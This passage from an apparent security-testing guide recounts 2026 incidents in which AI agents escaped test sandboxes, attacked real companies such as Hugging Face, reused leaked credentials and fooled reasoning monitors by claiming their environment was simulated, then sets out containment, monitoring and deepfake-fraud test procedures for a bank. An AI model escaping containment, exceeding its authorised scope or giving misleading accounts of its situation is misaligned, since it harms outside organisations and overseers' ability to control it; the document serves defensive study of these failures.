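Many security practitioners favour the second explanation. CSO Online, a trade publication, interviewed about half a dozen of them in October. They rejected misalignment as the cause and blamed AI companies for neglecting security basics, according to a second-hand summary in *The Agents Didn’t Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026). Bernard Montel, a technology chief at the security company Tenable, argues in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that models have no will of their own and do what developers optimised them to do, sometimes by a shortcut the developers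 failed to foresee. He thinks calling an agent rogue excuses poor engineering and draws attention away from strict permissions and isolation. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, another security company, sees the Hugging Face breach as mainly a failure of containment (*When AI doesn’t know the target is real*).

Both companies sell security products, but the incident reports support much of what they say. Irregular's networks had an open connection that nobody had checked. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its evaluation as it ran. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for a shared service, and its staff let a run continue after an alarm. In July Anthropic also judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told its models that everything they could reach was a simulation.

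Two months later Anthropic revised that judgement, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. On closer study, Anthropic found biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and recklessness, in which a model was willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through its attack and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. So the false information in the prompt can't fully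 explain what the model did.

Differences between models in the same test also suggest that the environment alone does not determine the outcome. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The internal research model decided to stop in the original incident, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

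The models' instructions also affected their behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, the instructions and software from its public coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1 percent of their previous level. These results give some support to both sides, since the models' behaviour was partly at fault but the testers could have improved it easily.

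Weak security explains the Anthropic and AISI cases well, but the OpenAI case less completely. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and at AISI a closed connection would have prevented the contact with outsiders. OpenAI did have a barrier, and the agents used previously unknown flaws to get past it. A stronger barrier and a prompt response to the alarm in June might well have stopped them, but such a defence has to hold against a model that keeps looking for a way out, and building it becomes harder as models become more capable.

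Misalignment can also weaken security controls. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A tester who has switched off an adversary's safeguards therefore can't rely mainly on the adversary's good behaviour, or its account of what it is doing, to protect outsiders.

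### Leaked attacks, stray deepfakes and false emergencies

Test material can also do harm after the test is over. Agents have reused what other agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack in a shared storage area and used them to regain administrator control (OpenAI). At AISI, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Anyone who found those instructions, including criminals, could have read them.

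Outsiders also target the organisations that run tests. METR (2026) reports two security incidents, including one in March in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, so the incident is not evidence that a collection of attacks was stolen.

The danger of such a theft is so far inferred from what a collection contains. A bank that has filled a grid with its strongest attacks has a list of its own weaknesses, sorted by the harm they allow. The list is most valuable to a thief before the bank fixes those weaknesses. A trained attacker model remains useful for longer because it can write new attacks after the old ones stop working. It is also easy to copy. The one that Padmakumar and colleagues trained has about 8 billion parameters, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at the usual precision and fit on a memory stick.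 After the July incident, OpenAI treated its research model as hazardous, moving the stored versions into restricted storage and removing the copies its researchers had been using.

If everything stays secret, other researchers can't check or build on the tests. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident for this reason. Releasing a collection is easier to justify if it helps others study a repaired weakness than if it is full of attacks that still work.

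Test deepfakes could circulate as real, though this hazard too has been argued rather than documented. The bank's fakes show volunteers asking to open accounts or approve payments. Testers select them for realism and send them through the channels customers use, so a leaked file is already a finished forgery. The bank may know the file is fake, but another bank or a relative of the volunteer would not. Deleting the original doesn't remove any copies that a detector's supplier or an outside laboratory has kept.

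Exercises can cause harm when people mistake them for emergencies. An employee who receives a convincing fake call might freeze a real customer's account or call the police. This risk, too, is inferred from how such tests work, but the opposite mistake occurred in the 2026 incidents, when Claude models treated real companies as part of an exercise and OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after tracing an alarm to a test. A bank that calls its fraud desk with fake emergencies every week could teach its employees to assume that a real impostor's call is a test and delay the call back.

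## Containment, legal permission and records

Most precautions against these harms are ordinary security engineering that a test team can put in place before the first run. In summer 2026, even well-funded laboratories lacked several of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices.

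### Choosing the generator and sealing it in

The team should use the least capable generator that lets it answer its question, because a generator can't misuse abilities or tools it doesn't have. The bank's threat model assumes a fraud group with generators that anyone can buy, so the team can answer most of its questions with recordings and a human caller. Results from an unreleased research model would apply to a different attacker.

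If the test needs an agent, the team can first check how it behaves when it can't succeed. Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that it can't be solved within the rules. An agent that breaks the rules in such an exercise is a poor choice for a test connected to anything real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because Anthropic still finds the most worrying behaviours hard to identify before release.

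The next precaution is to test the isolation, because a connection that everyone believes is closed may be open. Before each session, a program inside the sandbox tries to contact a server the team owns outside it, and someone checks whether anything arrived. The program should also try to get out through every internal service the sandbox can use, because OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet and escaped through the service that supplied their software packages.

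Anthropic recommends that a cyber test have no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's interface, with the access keys stored outside the sandbox. After checking this setup, the team has the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This rehearsal should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

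A second barrier protects against undiscovered flaws in the first. OpenAI now puts its riskiest code in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole group of computers. If each barrier failed in 1 run in 100, independently of the other, both would fail in 1 run in 10,000. But real barriers are seldom fully independent. A password that opens both, or one engineer's mistaken belief about the setup, could raise that rate to 1 in 100.

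The prompt adds another layer of containment. Anthropic wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

### Names, budgets and a way to finish

Invented targets need names that can't belong to anyone, or an agent may attack a real company with the same name. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for this purpose, and North American telephone companies set aside 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction. The bank should also check its invented customers against its list of real ones.

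Limits on money, time and scope reduce the harm a mistake can do. They have to be enforced outside the generator, for example by a telephone system that connects only to listed numbers, because an agent can ignore a limit in its prompt. Time limits also make misbehaviour less likely. OpenAI found that the longer it let its agents work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the unauthorised message board.

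Agents also need a way to finish the task without cheating, so Anthropic tells evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. Broken tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults that included broken tasks and rewards that agents could get by cheating.

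Such faults can also change how the model behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model didn't misbehave to the same degree before that training. A bank that trains its own adversary should therefore check whether the adversary can earn rewards by cheating.

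The advice on solvable tasks is hard to apply to a test of defences, because the bank hopes its impostor has no way in. The bank can confirm that the task works by running it on a copy of the system with a known weakness. In the real test, the adversary should be able to report that it found no way in, and that report should score higher than a success achieved by breaking the rules.

### Stopping a run and warning people

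One named person, with a deputy, must be able to stop the test without asking permission. This guards against alarms that people see but don't act on, as happened at OpenAI in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, a monitor that reads the models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

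OpenAI estimated afterwards that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its training, where human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. The person who can stop a test should therefore not be the one who has promised its results by a deadline.

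An hour is also too long for some tests. In the bank's payment channel, the money leaves 30 minutes after approval, so the person in charge has to listen to the calls as they happen. Anthropic has built a classifier for agents that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

The team also has to warn the people and companies that the test could affect, because they might mistake it for a real attack. For the bank, these include the telephone company, the firm that hosts the test system, the detector's supplier and the head of the fraud desk. The team has to keep the schedule from the employees who take the calls but share it with a few of their managers.

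### What each run should leave behind

Companies can discover faults in a test environment long after the test. Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter to Anthropic that the company's April incident went undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had none left to examine.

A commentary in the trade publication SC Media argues that every run should leave a dated record, like the one engineers keep when they change a live system. The table follows the commentary's list and adds the approvals, the person on duty and a fingerprint of the logs.

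| Entry | Why someone may need it later |
|---|---|
| Version of the test software and environment | To find every run that used a faulty version |
| Network access in effect, with the time of the last check | To tell whether the generator could have reached outsiders |
| List of targets, including names, numbers and accounts | To identify a real person or company that shared a name |
| Model version and the safeguards that were on | To compare the run with what the client authorised |
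| Whether other clients' tests used the same machines or services | To trace a fault found in someone else's test |
| Dates, approvals and the person on duty | To establish who accepted the risk and who could have stopped the run |
| Location of the logs and their digital fingerprint | To find the evidence and show that nobody has altered it |

The entries should describe the setup as it ran, which can differ from what the team intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A record copied from the company's policy would have listed the classifiers as active. The network log also has to come from equipment the generator can't reach, because an agent may falsify its own transcript.

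### What the client should be told later

Contracts for security tests usually require the tester to notify the client if something goes wrong in that client's test. According to the SC Media commentary, this is too narrow. Irregular, the contractor whose tests had an open connection, traced its customers' public disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario. A client whose test had gone smoothly could still have used the faulty setup, and a typical contract would not have entitled that client to be told.

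The commentary proposes two clauses. The first requires the tester to notify every client whose runs used a faulty environment, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. The second lets a client ask the tester to check past runs and report which ones the faulty version affected. Large AI developers can often get this information through their working relationship with the tester, but a smaller client may need a written right to it.

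The commentary limits the duty to serious faults in something the client's own runs used, and requires the tester to report only on those runs. These limits protect other clients' secrets and prevent a flood of trivial notices. Keeping the records is a more serious burden, but a much smaller one than reconstructing months of tests from incomplete logs. The contract should also specify how long the tester keeps the records, because the tester needs them to answer the client.

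### Permission to imitate a real person

The bank can authorise attacks only on its own systems, so the team also needs permission from the detector's supplier, the hosting company and the telephone company to attack theirs. A deepfake also requires permission from the person it imitates.

In the UK and the EU, a recording of a recognisable face or voice is personal data, and the rules are stricter when a system uses it to identify someone. UK law requires an impact assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, the government told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Cloning the faces and voices of 200 people to deceive a bank probably requires one. The assessment sets out what the bank will do with the recordings, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk.

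Volunteers are the safest choice of people to imitate in test deepfakes, and they can supply the kind of holiday clips and voice messages that a criminal would find online. If the bank asks employees, they must be able to refuse without their manager knowing, because they may not feel free to turn down their employer. The bank already has thousands of selfie videos from real applicants, but those people supplied them to open an account. Public figures haven't consented either, even if their speeches are online.

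The consent form should say what the fakes will show, who will receive them and when the bank will delete them. It should also explain the limits of withdrawing consent. The bank can delete its own copy of a recording, but if the supplier has already trained a detector on it, removing the recording's influence is very difficult. The supplier, and any outside company that runs a commercial generator on its own servers, should therefore need separate consent before using any recording for training. The generator's terms of use may also forbid impersonation altogether.

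### Material that testers may not make

Teams that test content filters face stricter laws, because some of the images those filters should stop are illegal to make, even if they are kept private. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. Earlier law covered only the sharing of such images.

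New EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. A team in the EU shouldn't assume that testing is exempt.

UK law treats realistic fake images of child sexual abuse much like photographs. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the offence in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A developer that asks its own model for such an image to test its safeguards may therefore commit an offence if the safeguards fail. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government gave this risk of prosecution as a reason for a new testing defence.

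The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the Secretary of State the power to create that defence for people authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers have made regulations and authorised the tester. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The government later widened the proposal to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

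The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026. Once it is, a team that holds a modified model for testing will need a defence for the model as well as for any images. The Act has a defence for preventing or investigating crime, but the accused must prove it, and it doesn't extend to the separate offence of making an image. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the testing power as letting relevant organisations hold such models.

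Without authorisation, a team has to use substitutes for illegal material. One kind of filter compares each upload with a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and can block a match without anyone viewing it, as Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains. To test the filter, the team can add the fingerprint of a harmless photograph to a test copy of the list, upload the photograph, and check that the system blocks and reports it. This tests everything except whether the real list is complete.

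Filters for new images are harder to test. A team can train a copy of the filter to flag something harmless, such as pictures of a particular toy, then upload one and check that it triggers the alarm and the report. That tests the response but doesn't measure how well the filter recognises abuse. To measure recognition, the developer can send its filter to an organisation with legal permission to hold real material, which runs the test on its own premises and returns only the error rates. The need for such arrangements may grow, because the UK regulator Ofcom plans to require certain services to detect previously unknown abuse images. Those duties should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves.

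When testing for intimate images of adults, a team can ask a service for a harmless edit of the same kind, such as putting a consenting volunteer in a different coat, and see whether the service checks for the person's permission first.

### Telling others about a weakness

The team should agree on who will receive its reports before a test begins, although OWASP's manual places reporting near the end. Whoever can repair the weakness needs to know first. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of its package service, about a flaw, a day after responders had found signs that agents had taken control of the service. Anyone the test has harmed also needs to know, even if nobody yet understands the cause. OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to tell Hugging Face, the kind of delay that good records would shorten.

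Security researchers commonly give a supplier about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A weakness in a deepfake detector may take longer to fix if the supplier has to retrain the detector, and other banks may use the same product. The bank should send the supplier its evidence through a secure channel and ask it to warn other customers, so that they can send doubtful applicants to a branch in the meantime. If the supplier does nothing, the bank can publicly announce the weakness and recommend the same precaution without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

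Notifying a developer before publication helps less when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. Dheekonda and colleagues did not notify Meta before publishing their results on Llama Scout. A short notice would have been little trouble, though, and could have helped Meta with later versions.

A published report should include the threat model, the number of attempts, the failure and false positive rates, and the types of generator used. Other banks can learn from these without receiving a ready-made attack. The fakes and the exact settings that got them past the checks should stay private at least until the weakness is fixed. Even then, publishing the volunteers' recordings requires their consent.

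### An authorisation for the bank test

The bank can put its permission on one page that the test team carries. In this example, each test payment is $51,000, just above the threshold for approval by call. Eighty successful calls could put $4.08 million in transit if the payments overlapped, so the page allows only one open payment at a time.

| Item | What the bank authorises |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how often an impostor opens an account or obtains a payment above $50,000, against the marks in the specification |
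| Dates | Four weeks from 1 March 2027, weekdays from 9:00 to 16:00 |
| People imitated | 200 adult volunteers with written consent; no customers, public figures or children |
| Generators | Seven listed voice and video generators that anyone can buy or download; no agents; a person starts every attempt |
| Account opening | Three attempts per volunteer, 600 in all: 100 volunteers on a screen held to the camera, 100 by direct input to an isolated copy of the system |
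| Payment calls | Two calls for each of 40 volunteers, 80 in all, only to the listed bank numbers |
| Money | The bank's own funds, $51,000 per payment, one open payment at a time, to an outside account that the bank controls |
| Out of scope | Real customers' accounts, employees' private phones, the supplier's own systems, all sexual material |
| Checks before each session | Isolation measured; telephone list tested; invented names compared with the customer list; logs running |
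| Who can stop the test | The test lead or the head of fraud operations, alone and without giving reasons; restarting requires both |
| Automatic stop | A call reaches an unlisted person, a test affects a real account, someone contacts the police, or a log fails |
| Told in advance | Head of fraud operations, duty security manager, telephone company, hosting company, detector supplier, the bank's contact at its regulator |
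| Records | One record per attempt, kept for two years; recordings and fakes deleted after the retest, and within 12 months at the latest |
| Disclosure | Head of fraud operations on the day of a confirmed failure; supplier within one working day; anyone harmed, immediately |
| Signatures | Head of payments, head of security, data protection officer, legal counsel; the detector supplier for its software |

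## Testing the response of staff, procedures and network defences

In each of the 80 payment calls in the bank's test, the detector's score only partly determines whether the money leaves. An alarm prevents a loss only if an employee sees it, believes it and passes it to someone who can stop the payment, and that person acts before the money is gone.

Suppose the software flags 96 percent of cloned voices. Employees notice 95 percent of these alarms, believe 80 percent of the ones they notice, and escalate 90 percent of the ones they believe. The fraud desk acts in time on 85 percent of the cases it receives. Together, these rates mean the bank stops about 56 percent of impostors. A perfect detector would raise that to only 58 percent, while getting employees to believe 95 percent of the alarms they notice would raise it to 66 percent. Employees may struggle to keep believing the alarms,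 though, because when impostors are rare, nearly all the alarms from a detector that just meets the bank's limit are false.

The same holds for network defences. After the incidents of summer 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough without real-time oversight and a response plan.

### Measuring a response

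The bank needs measures that show where the chain broke as well as whether money left.

| Measure | Definition | Figure to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | Share of requests that an employee confirms through a second channel before the money leaves | Separate rates for impostors and genuine customers |
| Time to report | Minutes from the start of a fake call until a report reaches the fraud desk | Share of fake calls that nobody reported |
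| Time to stop the loss | Minutes from approval until someone blocks the payment | Share of approved fake payments blocked within 30 minutes |
| False escalation rate | Share of genuine requests that staff refuse, or still hold when the 30 minutes are up | Length of the delay for each customer |

A second channel is one that the caller didn't choose, such as the phone number on file, so a number that the caller has just supplied doesn't count. The bank's specification left open whether calling back about a genuine request is a false escalation. Under the definition used here, it isn't if the call confirms the request within 30 minutes of approval. Money doesn't leave until then in any case, so the call doesn't delay the payment, and the bank doesn't count it as a hold.

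Average response times can make a bank's response look better than it was if they leave out the payments nobody stopped. Suppose employees approve ten fake payments, and the fraud desk blocks six of them after 6, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 28 minutes. The median of those six times is 13.5 minutes, but the other four payments went through. The bank should therefore first report that it stopped 60 percent of the payments, and count the other four as failures rather than missing data.

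When the clock starts matters just as much. AISI's response to its July incident looks fast measured from the alarm, but slow measured from the first harmful act, three days earlier. For the bank, the time to report runs from the start of the call, because an impostor is already at work while the employee is deciding.

### How well people recognise fakes

The employee on the call is one of the bank's monitors, and people are poor at spotting fakes without help. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Das found that US adults recognised about 71 percent of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-generated, but only 54 percent of images from models released since 2025. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found a rate of 54 percent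 in a separate test that asked 165 people to tell selected Midjourney images from real photographs.

Other studies give higher figures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online game and found that 62 percent were right. In an experiment described in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*, participants correctly identified 76 percent of AI images and 74 percent of real photographs. They did better when they had longer to look, and much better on a second batch of images that had not been selected for being convincing. These studies used different generators and images, so the spread between 54 and 76 percent is not surprising. The lower figures are probably the better guide for a bank, since a competent impostor uses a recent generator and throws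 away the bad attempts.

A bank that tells its employees to call back whenever they have doubts is relying on a poor guide to whether the caller is genuine. PC Gamer's *New research suggests folks are relying on 'outdated visual cues'* describes a study at UNSW Sydney in which 125 people sorted 20 faces into real and artificial. They averaged 11 correct answers, and their confidence didn't match their performance. The 36 participants with exceptional ability to recognise faces did only slightly better than the others.

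All of these tests used still images with almost no context, while a payment call comes with a voice, a story and an account history. The voice doesn't seem to help people spot a fake much. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and a real recording to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. Context may help more, because an employee can notice that a customer has never paid anyone abroad before, although a fraud group will also choose a story to fit the victim.

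### Why one fraud succeeded and another failed

Two cases from 2024 show how much the outcome of an attempted fraud depends on the employee's response. The engineering company Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) through its Hong Kong office. According to Hong Kong police, an employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, and suspected fraud. The employee stopped suspecting it after joining a video meeting with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office, about a week after the first contact.

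The main failure was in verification rather than detection by eye. The employee had noticed something wrong, but the impostors supplied the meeting that seemed to confirm their own message. A call to head office before the first transfer would probably have exposed them. Spreading the money over fifteen payments didn't help to catch the fraud, because the same deceived person made all of them.

A Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and had his southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a confidential acquisition. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. When asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

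The question worked because the answer came from a private conversation and because the executive knew Vigna well and thought quickly. Bank employees have never met most of their customers, and a determined fraud group may have read the customer's email. Calling back the number on file doesn't require an employee to know the customer or think as quickly. It is also easier to test, because an observer can record whether the employee made the call.

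Two cases can't show how often such frauds work, particularly as companies have more reason to publicise an attempt that failed than one that succeeded. There are other examples of both. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, guidance published by the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA in September 2023, describes an impostor who began with a poor-quality WhatsApp call to an employee, moved to a video meeting, blamed the connection and switched to text messages to ask for money. The employee became suspicious and broke off contact. The agencies recommend verifying identity in real time, especially for payments, and rehearsing the response.

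### Controlled tests on employees

Randomised tests provide better evidence of how often people act on a fraudulent message, although most concern email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in four groups. The share of recipients who clicked on the link was 12 percent for ordinary junk mail, 54 percent for emails that human experts had written for each recipient, 54 percent for emails that AI had researched and written on its own, and 56 percent when the AI had some human help.

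The automated emails clearly drew more clicks than the junk mail. But each group had only about 25 people, so the equal scores for AI and human experts don't show that the two are equally good. The more important limit for a bank is that the study counted only clicks. It didn't test whether someone could persuade a colleague to release $51,000, or whether procedures would prevent harm after a click.

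Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, also studied the response. They sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. Employees' reports exposed new campaigns quickly, and the staff who handled the reports could cope with the number. An early report can protect everyone else who received the same email, including people who would not have recognised the fake. A payment call has only one recipient, so a report protects other employees of the bank only if the impostor calls one of them later and the warning has already reached that person.

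There is much less evidence on live voice clones used against working employees, and much of it comes from companies that sell training or detectors. A bank that wants to know how its own staff would respond has to run an exercise.

### Tabletop exercises for election officials

The easiest test to run is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through how they would respond to a series of invented events. In December 2023 Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held one for the state's election officials that included deepfakes of himself. His office later ran similar sessions for other groups, including journalists.

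Arizona's officials were still rehearsing in 2026, but for different threats. KJZZ's *Election officials, advocacy groups prep for possibility of ICE agents at polls* (2026) describes a session in Pinal County about federal agents arriving at the election centre with warrants. Officials practised a new policy of asking for the warrant and sending a copy to their attorney. Neighbouring Pima County has drafted lawsuits with a few blanks to fill in on the day. Neither example involves deepfakes, but the same kind of preparation would suit a bank, because people under pressure have fewer decisions to make if the next step is already written down.

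CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to help election officials rehearse for potential risks, but the second Trump administration scaled back the agency's support for the states, according to Votebeat's *I don’t trust you* (2026). Participants in an August call between the agency and state officials said it offered no concrete support for that year's election.

A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a payment, or that the fraud desk's number is out of date. The bank can fix obvious gaps like these first. The exercise can't measure the time to report or the verification rate, because participants are expecting a deepfake and saying "I would call back" takes no effort. To measure those, the bank needs to make live calls to employees who don't know which calls are tests.

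### Preparing the bank's exercise

The volunteers have already consented to the imitation of their voices, but they must also be available by phone during the test and know what to say if someone calls them back. They should hear the finished clone and read the script beforehand, since someone who agrees to voice cloning in general may still object to its use in a plea for money after an invented accident. They can withdraw at any time before the call begins.

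Asking employees to agree to each call would spoil the test. The bank can instead tell them that it runs unannounced tests during the year, agree the rules with their representatives, and promise not to use individual results for discipline. The promise also helps keep the measured reporting times accurate, because an employee who expects punishment for approving a fake payment has a reason not to report it. The time to report would then reflect fear of the bank as much as the speed of its procedures.

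A language model writes the events from the bank's specification, its published procedure and the details of an invented business. It produces an opening request, the employee's most likely replies and the event that follows each reply. A fraud specialist removes anything implausible. The authorisation rules out agents, so the model finishes its work before the call. During the test, a person makes the call through voice-cloning software, and a controller chooses the next branch based on what the employee does.

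The bank uses the same opening for every employee in a given scenario and calculates the verification rate from their responses to it, so the results are comparable even though the events adapt. The later branches, which the bank reports separately, show whether and how the response fails.

### One call, minute by minute

In this scenario, the volunteer plays the owner of a small building company. The cloned voice asks for a $51,000 payment to a new supplier, and the controller follows one of two branches.

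| Time | If the employee approves | If the employee calls back or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The cloned voice makes the request | The same |
| 14:06 | The payment is approved and the 30 minutes begin | The real volunteer answers the call back and denies making the request, or the caller gives up |
| 14:16 | The volunteer rings the bank's general line about a payment notice she doesn't recognise | The cloned voice rings again and reaches a different employee |
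| 14:20 | Observers check whether the general line has alerted the fraud desk | Observers check whether the second employee has received a warning |
| 14:36 | The money leaves, unless someone has blocked it | The test ends, unless the second employee has approved the payment |

The left-hand branch tests whether the bank can still recover after its first employee has been deceived. The volunteer's call gives the bank a clear signal with 20 minutes left, and recovery depends on whether the person on the general line knows where to send it. The right-hand branch tests whether one employee's refusal protects the next employee. If the first employee refuses the payment but tells nobody, the bank is just as exposed to the second call. If the second employee approves the payment, a new 30-minute period begins and the controller switches to the left-hand branch.

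Observers record what people do and when, and leave explanations for the debrief. One observer listens to the call. An unfamiliar observer at the fraud desk would give the exercise away, so the team relies on phone records and the payment system's log there.

The caller, the volunteer, the controller and the two people who can stop the test share a stop word, a phrase unlikely to come up in a normal call. Any of them can end the exercise at once by saying it. The employee doesn't know the stop word, so the caller has to use it on the employee's behalf, for instance if the employee becomes distressed. If a real emergency occurs during the four weeks, the head of fraud operations must be able to confirm to staff that it isn't a test.

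### Genuine requests that look suspicious

Employees could pass every test that uses a fake call by refusing all unusual requests, so some of the unusual calls have to be genuine. Volunteers make these calls in their own voices and from their own test accounts. For example, one volunteer has a heavy cold and needs to pay an auction house that day, and another is calling from abroad on a bad line.

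As with the recordings for the detector test, each fake call needs a matching genuine call, with the same story, urgency and line quality. If employees can't tell a clone by ear, they should verify genuine and fake calls equally often. The results should differ only after the employee calls back, when the bank releases the genuine payment and blocks the fake one. A large difference in verification rates would mean that employees were still choosing which callers to check, and they could choose wrongly with a better clone.

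The bank plans 100 genuine calls, 80 of them matched to the 80 fake calls, and has to add the genuine calls to its authorisation. That makes 180 calls in 20 working days, or nine a day. Only one test payment may be open at a time, so at about 36 minutes per call, nine calls take almost five and a half hours of the seven-hour test window. The schedule fits, but calls that run through the second branch and start a new 30-minute period will use some of the spare time.

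The pass marks are strict because the samples are small. The bank allows losses for at most 2 in 100 victims, but it has only 40 volunteers for the payment calls, so a single loss (2.5 per 100) exceeds that limit. It can refuse or hold at most three of the 100 genuine requests and still pass.

### The debrief

The team talks to each employee on the same day, before memory fades. It asks what they noticed, what they thought was happening and why they made the choices they did. It reveals whether the caller was genuine only after these questions, because people who already know the answer tend to remember having suspected it. The team then goes through the log with the employee and compares it with their account. An employee who never saw the software's alarm needs a different remedy from one who saw it and assumed it was another false alarm.

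Same-day debriefs can affect later results because employees talk to one another. The bank asks them to keep the exercise to themselves and checks whether the verification rate rises over the four weeks. If it does, the first week is probably the best guide to normal behaviour.

Finally, the team has to undo the test's effects by cancelling any remaining holds, removing fraud markers from the volunteers' records and telling anyone who raised an alarm that they were right to do so. A forgotten marker could stop a volunteer's real bank card from working, which would be a small but genuine harm.

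### AI agents against simulated networks

The equivalent of the live call for computer networks is a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. AI agents can now carry out whole attacks on these ranges, and the clearest results come from AISI. Those results show what the attackers can do, but much less about how well a security team would respond.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an agent that doesn't finish still gets credit for the milestones it reached. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10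 attempts and averaging 22 steps (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

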